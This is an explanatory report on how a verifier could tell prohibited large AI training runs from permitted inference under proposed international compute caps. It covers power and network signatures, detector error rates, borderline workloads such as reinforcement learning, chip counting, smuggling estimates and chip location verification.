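# Telling Prohibited Frontier Training from Permitted Inference at a Distance

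## The rule to be checked and the two kinds of computing

Training and inference are the two main uses of AI chips. Training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs without changing its weights. Companies train a new model for weeks or months, and they run inference all day to answer customers' questions with an existing model.

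Several proposed international agreements would ban or cap large training runs, because they produce more capable models, but would let people keep using existing models. The same chips can do both jobs. A data center can switch from answering questions to training a model from one day to the next, and a visitor at the gate would not notice. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks whether the operator keeps the agreement. The verifier has to tell the two uses apart, but the operator may not want to help and the verifier may not have access to the building.

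### A draft of the rule

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out such a rule in treaty language. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft agreement has fifteen articles and would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition of states.

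The draft limits the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, in a whole training run. No party may permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance. The developer reports the code, the data and the expected total, and American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both agree in writing. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

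A tighter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of an existing model. All training of models older than the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the rule is meant to prevent large changes to these models.

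A training run is defined broadly as any process that optimises a model's parameters, whether by the usual gradient methods or by some other kind of search or learning. Prompting a model changes no weights, so it falls outside the definition, and inference has no FLOP limit. The coalition's technical body could also exempt fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Some workloads, such as reinforcement learning, mix training and inference, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

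The ceiling is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. The draft restricts research on such algorithms for the same reason.

The draft tracks chips because nobody can see a FLOP total from outside a building. It counts them in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 is a data-center processor that performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. Governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into facilities they declare to the coalition. They would file a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and renew it at least every 90 days. Monitors would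 follow new chips from the factory to the declared site.

The number 16 comes from a calculation. An H100 runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and at half its top 8-bit speed it performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. Sixteen such chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban with a small hidden cluster would be slow. Large sites are much faster. A thousand chips reach 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, 10,000 chips in 28 hours, and 100,000 chips in under three hours. At a declared site of that size, the verifier already knows where the chips are but has to find out what they are doing before the run ends.

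For Scher and colleagues, monitoring a chip starts with determining whether it is running an existing model or training a new one. The draft leaves the choice of method open. It lists inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chip, and declarations by the operator that the verifier can test by rerunning the declared work. Where no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a breach could bring sanctions and, in the extreme, cyber or military action.

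### What states have agreed to by December 2026

No binding international limit on the scale of training is in force. What exists is a set of calls, voluntary pledges and talks.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states on 23 November 2026 to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to back it with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), described the appeal only as a request to begin discussions. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that cooperation should include common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), but he proposed no figure for training.

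The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 goes further on paper, because companies signed it too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and the signatories: nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developers promise mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training, and the text calls verification urgent. It does not limit how much computing a developer may use. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint by the French safety group CeSIA that the pledge lacks teeth.

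The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, and neither signed in Paris. Their own talks have been less ambitious. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, counted this among the useful steps at a meeting without major breakthroughs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither step covers training. In September, President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

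Some developers want more oversight than their governments have offered. OpenAI called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Such an organisation would need a way to check whether developers had slowed down.

### One training iteration

Training proceeds in iterations, each with the same four steps. For example, an operator might train a language model with 70 billion weights on 2,000 H100s, with each chip performing 10^15 FLOP per second. In each iteration, the chips process a batch of 4 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

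In the *forward pass*, the chips run the batch through the model, which predicts each next token. Each token takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2 FLOP, for a total of 140 billion FLOP.

The chips then run the *backward pass*, working back from the errors in those predictions to find how each weight should change. Every layer needs two calculations, each about as large as its forward-pass calculation. The first finds how the error depends on the layer's weights. The second finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, a result the chips need before they can process the layer below. The backward pass therefore takes about 4 FLOP per weight per token, twice as much as the forward pass.

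The two passes together take 6 FLOP per weight per token, or 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP for the batch. The 2,000 chips finish this in a little under a second.

*Exchange of results.* The operator runs many copies of the model across the chips, and each copy computes its own set of corrections, or gradients, from a different part of the batch. The chips must average these sets to keep the copies identical. At two bytes per weight, one set is 140 gigabytes. Part of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass, but in ordinary synchronised training no chip starts the next iteration until the averages are complete.

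*Optimizer update.* Each chip applies the averaged corrections to its share of the weights. Common optimizers also keep running averages for every weight. Together, the weights, gradients and running averages typically take up about 16 bytes per weight. For this model, a complete copy takes up 1.1 terabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights alone.

Then the next batch begins. The iteration cadence is the rate at which this cycle repeats, about once a second in large runs. The operator in this example would repeat the cycle roughly 600,000 times in six days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

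### One inference request

Now suppose the same model has finished training and runs on eight H100s, and a user sends it a 2,000-token question. The chips produce the answer in two phases.

The first is prefill, in which the chips read the prompt. They can process all 2,000 tokens in parallel, using each weight they fetch from memory for every token, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill takes about 2.8 × 10^14 FLOP, which eight chips finish in under a tenth of a second. The chips keep some intermediate results for each token so they do not have to read the prompt again.

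During decode, the next stage, the chips generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token they must read all 140 gigabytes of weights, but they perform only 140 billion operations, one for each byte. An H100 can perform nearly 300 operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so memory speed limits decoding and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. Eight chips need about 5 milliseconds to read the weights once, so an answer of 500 tokens takes at least 2.5 seconds. Operators recover much of the lost capacity by decoding for many users at once, using each reading of the weights for all of them.

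Inference has no backward pass, no gradients to average and no optimizer update, so it leaves the weights unchanged.

### What a sensor might catch

The four steps of an iteration leave physical traces, and the clearest from a distance is in the power supply. A chip draws more power while it computes than while it waits for the exchange, and in training all the chips wait at about the same moment. If each of the 2,000 chips, which can draw up to 700 watts, draws 300 watts less during the wait, the whole site's demand swings by 600 kilowatts about once a second, for days.

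If the same chips run inference in 250 groups of eight, with each group serving its own users, each group's power draw may still swing by 2.4 kilowatts. But the groups swing at unrelated times, so most of the swings cancel. The sum of unrelated fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number, so the site's typical swing is 2.4 × √250, or about 38 kilowatts, with no regular rhythm. The gap widens at larger sites, because ten times as many chips produce ten times the synchronised swing but only about three times the unsynchronised one.

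Training and inference also differ in how their power use varies over a day. A chatbot's power use rises and falls with its users' activity, whereas a training run draws about the same average power day and night. This is weak evidence by itself, because an operator may legitimately run inference on a large batch of documents overnight.

Traffic between chips is the next trace. In training, every copy of the model must share 140 gigabytes of gradients at each iteration. In inference, a group of chips mostly receives and sends text, a few kilobytes per request. Scher and colleagues conclude that, with the algorithms of 2025, slow cables between groups of chips would prevent training but still allow inference. Their definition of a cluster includes chips whose machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits a second. At exactly that speed, a link would take 45 seconds to carry one set of gradients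 in the example above, while the whole iteration should take less than one second.

That argument has limits. Chips that share a single copy of a model also exchange a great deal of data during inference, so only the traffic between copies distinguishes training from inference. Training algorithms may also change to need less of that traffic. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, that developers will be able to train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency.

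The last trace is in memory, where training rewrites the weights at every iteration and inference never changes them. Power swings and traffic are by-products of how engineers currently arrange the work, and a different arrangement could alter them. No arrangement can remove the changes to the weights, because training means changing the weights. This trace is also the hardest to observe, since a verifier needs access to the chip's memory or at least a trustworthy record of it.

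### Where a verifier can stand

At the farthest distance, a verifier relies on satellites and public records and needs nobody's consent. Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling plant and substations, and planning permits and company accounts provide some of the missing details. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably track sites as small as about 10,000. A photograph can show how large a site is and whether it is operating, but not a rhythm that repeats every second.

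At the site boundary, the verifier can measure the heat leaving the buildings, check vehicles, and perhaps record how much data passes through the fibre-optic lines. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent from arms control. It allowed inspectors at the gates of former missile plants to weigh departing trucks and X-ray some of them, but not to enter the plants.

A meter on the power cable measures only the total demand of the site, including every chip, fan and pump. A training run on a tenth of the chips therefore has to stand out against the power use of the other nine tenths. To detect demand that rises and falls once a second, the meter must take more than two readings a second, so a billing meter that records every fifteen minutes is far too slow.

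Monitoring from inside the chip can reveal far more. Telemetry, the readings that a chip reports about itself, covers power, temperature and utilisation for each processor. A hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into the chip or its enclosure, could also record, prove or limit what the chip does. But the operator owns the chip, and Scher and colleagues expect current technology to contain security flaws that would let owners get round remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, they would rather have inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

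Closer inspection yields more information but requires more of the operator, who may have commercial or military secrets on the same machines. Harack and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between transparency and security. They separate unilateral methods, such as satellites and espionage, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state helps show that it is complying. In their view, unilateral methods reveal broadly what a country has invested in chips and power but are of limited use for learning what the chips compute. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

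Scher and colleagues are similarly cautious about measurements taken at the fence line. They write that power, heat and network measurements there "can provide some clues", but that reasonable assurance would probably require some combination of cameras, inspectors and on-chip mechanisms. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, so the two judgments are not fully independent.

### Alarms and errors

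Any of these measurements can feed a detector, a procedure that raises an alarm when the readings resemble training. A detector is judged by its detection rate, which is the share of real training it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of permitted activity it flags. An alarm set off by permitted activity is called a false positive.

Suppose that a verifier watches 100 sites for ten weeks and tests each week's readings separately, which makes 1,000 tests. Prohibited training takes place in 20 of those site-weeks. These are invented figures for a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%:

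| What the site did that week | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited training | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted activity | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detector catches 18 of the 20 violations, but 49 of its 67 alarms are false because permitted weeks are so much more common than violations. If every operator kept the agreement, the same detector would still raise about 50 alarms, all false. The verifier can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the prohibited training.

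An alarm is only the output of a detector. A finding is the verifier's considered conclusion that the operator broke the agreement, and it requires more evidence than a single reading.

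## Deciding which computing counts as prohibited training

A detector's error rates depend on what the agreement prohibits. Suppose a power meter flags a site that generates text for two minutes, trains on it for half a minute and repeats the cycle for weeks. The alarm is a true positive if the agreement prohibits that work and a false positive otherwise. The agreement's terms also determine which instruments are worth buying. An inspector can check a limit on the number of chips by counting them, but checking a limit on total FLOP requires a record of what each chip did and for how long.

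Negotiators have considered detection before when deciding what to prohibit. Scher and colleagues point out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons. A numerical limit like this avoids disputes over what a word such as "large" means.

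Two kinds of AI computing are easy to classify. Pre-training, in which a developer trains a model from scratch on a very large body of text, is training under any definition. Answering customers' questions with a finished model is inference. Developers also do a good deal of work that is harder to classify.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and developers rely on it to teach models to reason. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the current model writes several attempts at each task in a batch, such as mathematics problems, and a checking program or another model scores them. The chips then run forward and backward passes on the scored attempts and update the weights, so that successful approaches become more likely. The chips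 that write the attempts receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

Writing the attempts is ordinary prefill and decode, and developers often use the same software for it as for serving customers. It also usually takes up most of the time in each training step. In earlier measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected, generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, more than 90% of each step. In their own tests, which used shorter answers, it took 49% and 58%.

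The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that trained two Cantonese language models with two stages of reinforcement learning. In the first stage, generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one. In the second stage, where the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, it took 81% and 87%. *SortedRL* (2026) predicts that the share will grow further as models learn from longer tasks with many turns.

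The timing matters to a verifier as much as the share. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that two set-ups spent an average of 100 and 134 seconds per step on generation, and about 31 seconds each on training. A whole step lasted between two and a half and three minutes. A detector that looks for the one-second cadence of pre-training could therefore find a signal for at most about a fifth of the time.

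Reinforcement learning does differ from serving. The operator has all the tasks at the start of a batch instead of waiting for customers to send them. In systems that wait for every attempt to finish, some chips finish early and sit idle until the longest one ends, which could show up as a slow rise and fall in power. Developers are working to remove this idle time because it is expensive. Many now run generation and training at the same time on separate groups of chips, so the chips that only generate run no backward pass.

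The draft agreement's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the operations used to generate attempts count towards the total. Generating a token takes about a third as many FLOP as training on it, so if the developer trains on every attempt, counting generation adds only about a third to the total. A workable rule still has to count both, because generation takes up most of the chips' time, and if it were left out, a verifier who found thousands of chips generating text for a training run would have no breach to report.

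### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often to adapt it to one customer or subject. It is physically training, because it has all the steps of a pre-training iteration, including the optimizer update, but it usually runs on fewer chips or for less time.

Much training is legal. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, a company can fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens before it reaches 10^22 FLOP and needs the coalition's approval. A detector that recognised training perfectly would still raise false alarms at a site that did this every day, so the verifier also has to estimate the size of each run.

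### Inference that serves development

Some work changes no weights but helps a developer build the next model. One example is generating synthetic data, which is text written by an existing model to train a later one. The chips process a long queue of prompts day and night and store the output. From outside, this looks like serving customers, but without the daily rise and fall in demand. The draft agreement lists data generation among the methods used to create frontier models, but its FLOP limits do not cover it.

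A developer's training data may come from chips it does not own. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. A meter at the data center that ran Claude would have correctly recorded this work as inference.

Bulk evaluation runs a model on thousands of test questions and scores the answers. It is also inference, and its load stays steady until the test ends. Developers evaluate unfinished models during training, so a burst of evaluation may accompany a prohibited run, but safety testers also run bulk evaluations. The draft would let the coalition's technical body exempt safety evaluations.

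Long reasoning at inference is the hardest case for a rule about training, because it lets an existing model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes for tens of thousands of tokens. A reply with 20,000 tokens of working takes about forty times as much decoding as a reply of 500 tokens. All of this decoding is inference, often done while a customer waits.

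### How developers divide their computing

These borderline activities make up a large part of what AI companies do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. The share spent on research then rose. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and the company estimated that less than a third of it went on serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

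Across the whole industry, the split between training and inference is more even. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* puts data center power demand in 2025 at 23.1 gigawatts for AI training and 20.9 gigawatts for inference, and projects 62.2 and 93.3 gigawatts for 2030. The projection has only these two categories, so it doesn't count reinforcement learning separately.

The final training run of a released model accounts for a small part of research and development spending. Denain and Wu estimate its share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does, so the final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher than its share of spending.

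None of these estimates separates pre-training from reinforcement learning. *CantoneseLLM v2* separates them for a tiny project, whose main stage of reinforcement learning used 1,697 chip-hours, while continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training together used 327. The project started from existing models and did not have to pre-train them, so its ratio is a poor guide to a frontier developer's.

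A verifier at a developer's site should therefore expect a lot of training, most of it experiments. Many of these runs would be small enough to need no permission. In a hyperparameter search, a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings. The draft treats a large-scale search of this kind as a training run, but someone still has to decide, without help from sensors, which experiments belong to the same search.

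### If progress comes from work that looks like inference

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses the size of a pre-training run as a stand-in for danger, and warns that agreements may later have to focus on post-training or inference.

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so a rule about training can cover it, but the rule becomes harder to enforce as generation takes up more of the work. More of a prohibited run then looks like permitted serving, and the verifier has to rely on the short periods when the weights are being updated or on evidence from inside the chips.

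A ban on training does not cover long reasoning or research by AI systems. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have become much more capable since then, so people drafting an agreement now could not assume this is still true. If it isn't, the verifier needs to know what people are asking the models to do. A power meter cannot show this, because generating a recipe draws power in the same way as generating a research plan. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data center, so that the verifier at least knows where every copy is running. That requires far more access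 than a ban on training does.

### From a FLOP limit to chips and days

To check a FLOP limit, the verifier has to convert it into chip-days. If a training run achieves about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, each chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day. Dividing the limit by this daily figure gives the number of chip-days a run needs to reach the limit.

The first row below uses 10^26 FLOP, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. President Trump has since revoked the order. The other rows use the limits in the draft agreement.

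| Total FLOP | Rule | H100 chip-days | H100s needed for a 100-day run | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^26 | Reporting under the 2023 US order | 2,900,000 | 29,000 | 500 years |
| 10^24 | Ban on larger training runs | 29,000 | 290 | 5 years |
| 10^23 | Ban on larger post-training runs | 2,900 | 29 | 6 months |
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this level | 290 | 3 | 18 days |

The times for 16 chips are longer than those given by Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic. An operator could not reduce the official count by using lower precision, because the draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

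Renting the computing for a run of 10^24 FLOP costs between $1 million and $2 million at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range that Denain and Wu assume. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs a hundred times as much.

The 40% figure suits a well-run pre-training job but not reinforcement learning, where chips spend much of their time waiting for memory. For their main estimate, Denain and Wu assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of the peak, and their appendix gives a range of 1% to 10%. At 5% to 20%, a run needs two to eight times as many chip-days as the table shows. A verifier who saw only that the chips were busy and assumed 40% would overestimate the FLOP by the same factor, and might accuse an operator who had stayed within the limit. But a reinforcement learning run that breaks the limit also occupies more chips for longer, which makes it easier to notice.

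### Total FLOP, cluster size or a list

A limit on total FLOP comes closest to what the draft agreement is meant to control. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The weakness of a FLOP limit is that the verifier must know how many chips were used on a model, for how long and how intensively. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting" to address this. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and together they show that too few chip-days remain unexplained for a prohibited run. Over a year, a site with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days, so the register must account for more than 99% of them to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP.

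Cluster size is much easier to observe. An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the work they do, and large clusters are hard to hide. The draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents covers three eight-chip H100 servers in one building, or a single rack of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. But a cluster's use can't be determined from its size, so the draft uses size only to decide which clusters to monitor. Smaller clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily states could find clusters of 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. The 290 chips that could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days fall between those two sizes.

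A list of permitted workloads requires the operator to show that each job is on it. The list could settle borderline cases by name, for instance by allowing bulk evaluation and forbidding reinforcement learning. The draft uses a list more narrowly. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, and inspectors check the code. A list is the hardest of the three rules to enforce from a distance, because a permitted job and a prohibited one can have the same power use and traffic. It makes sense only where the verifier can read code or trust a record from the chip.

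### Algorithmic progress and revision

A fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^23 after about two years and 10^22 after a little over four, at which point its developer would need no permission. A single advance can also cause a large drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

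The usual reply is that the parties can lower the limit. The draft provides for this, and inspectors who monitor medium-sized runs would see whether small models were improving.

Revising the FLOP limit keeps it up to date, but verifiers then have to monitor smaller clusters. Each threefold cut in the limit requires a threefold cut in the cluster size that triggers monitoring, so a threshold of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years. Scher and colleagues accept that, on this trend, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

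Lowering a limit also takes political agreement. The head of the coalition's technical body could do it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

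## Counting chips through shipments and location checks

A verifier can monitor only the chips it knows about, and an operator with chips unknown to the verifier has no need to disguise a training run. Scher and Thiergart therefore make finding chips the first step. The verifier then excludes sites too small for a large training run and checks what the others are doing.

### From the factory to the site

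Few companies handle an AI chip while it is being made, but many handle it afterward. The Taiwanese company TSMC usually makes the processors on silicon wafers. A few companies supply high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's weights while the chip works. A packaging plant then joins the processor to the memory. IFP, a think tank in Washington, finds that the makers of all leading American AI chips compete for at least one of advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and packaging.

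A verifier could take a count at each step of production. A wafer has room for only so many processors, so wafer output sets a ceiling on the number of chips. Each chip model also needs a fixed amount of memory, so memory shipments set a second ceiling. Finished chips first exist at the packaging plant, where an inspector could record every serial number. Some processors are defective, but if the plant reported far fewer chips than the wafers and memory allowed, the verifier would want to know where the rest had gone.

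Chips are harder to track after packaging. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The remaining places to count chips are the server factory, the customs post and the data center.

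### The world stock

Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts. For Nvidia, it divides data-center revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then uses reported prices to calculate the number of chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released in January 2026, put the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. It covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but leaves out smaller chip designers.

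Epoch's later figures imply a total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, and Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it builds for Google, in the third quarter of 2026. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

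These estimates are good enough for studying the industry, but a verifier needs more exact ones. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in how its ownership estimates handled Oracle's chips. The error had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5%. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a million H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in three days.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and its record shows how well a government can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and a third of China's AI computing power.

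Epoch reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Two cases make up most of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has publicly accounted for the other 50,000, which Epoch counts as about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

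Epoch then guessed what share of smuggling has come to light. Its median guess is 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range of 10% to 80%. If every allegation is true, a detection rate of 80% implies about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, and 10% implies 2.8 million. Epoch considers this rate the biggest source of uncertainty in the first route.

The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal and journalists have interviewed the sellers. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume each one handles. Both numbers are uncertain, so the 90% range is even wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The median is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for the first estimate.

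Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch's. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS (2025) relied partly on 132 listings on Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker support than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch used the CNAS method for its second route.

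Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

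### What the missing chips could train

The table converts missing chips into possible training runs, again at 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP | Runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | Round number for illustration | 29 | 13 |
| 111,000 | Gap at Megaspeed | 26 | 14 |
| 290,000 | Low end of Epoch's smuggling range | 10 | 37 |
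| 660,000 | Epoch's central estimate | 4.4 | 83 |
| 1,600,000 | High end of Epoch's range | 1.8 | 200 |

These times assume that one operator controls all the missing chips and can make them work together. In practice, smuggled chips are spread among many buyers. One seller in China described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips, and another described a single order of 2,000. A government that wanted to break an agreement could gather more, but it would still have to house and power them.

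Chip counts are much less useful to the verifier for the draft agreement's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size could be completed in 100 days on 290 H100s, about one 70,000th of the world stock at the end of 2025. No count will ever be accurate enough to rule out such a run, but a good one can limit how many prohibited runs are possible and how large they could be.

Even with a perfect count, a verifier can work out only the chips' capacity, which sets an upper bound on training but doesn't show what the chips are doing. Ten thousand H100s can complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP in a year or spend that year answering customers' questions, and the shipping records would be identical.

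Some of the chips may not be running. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting to enter mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so this stockpile has nearly as much computing capacity as Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips.

### Locating a chip by its response time

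Shipping records show where a chip was meant to go, while location verification can check where it is now. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip returns a reply signed with its private key, a secret number that identifies it, and the server measures the delay.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 km between the server and the chip:

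maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a company in Malaysia, and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the landmark, so it is not in mainland China, which is about 2,000 km away at its nearest point. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area further, because the chip must lie within range of all of them.

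A slow reply proves much less. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, cables seldom run straight, and equipment along the way adds delay. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could therefore take 20 milliseconds to reply, which would also be consistent with a location in China. Such a delay would justify an inspection but would not be enough evidence for an accusation.

CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A timing error of a fifth of a millisecond shifts the distance bound by 30 km. The method can therefore show which country a chip is in, except near a border, but it cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers.

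GPS is more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. Timing checks also cost fairly little. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that software alone could do the job. Good worldwide accuracy would take fewer than 500 landmarks, according to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

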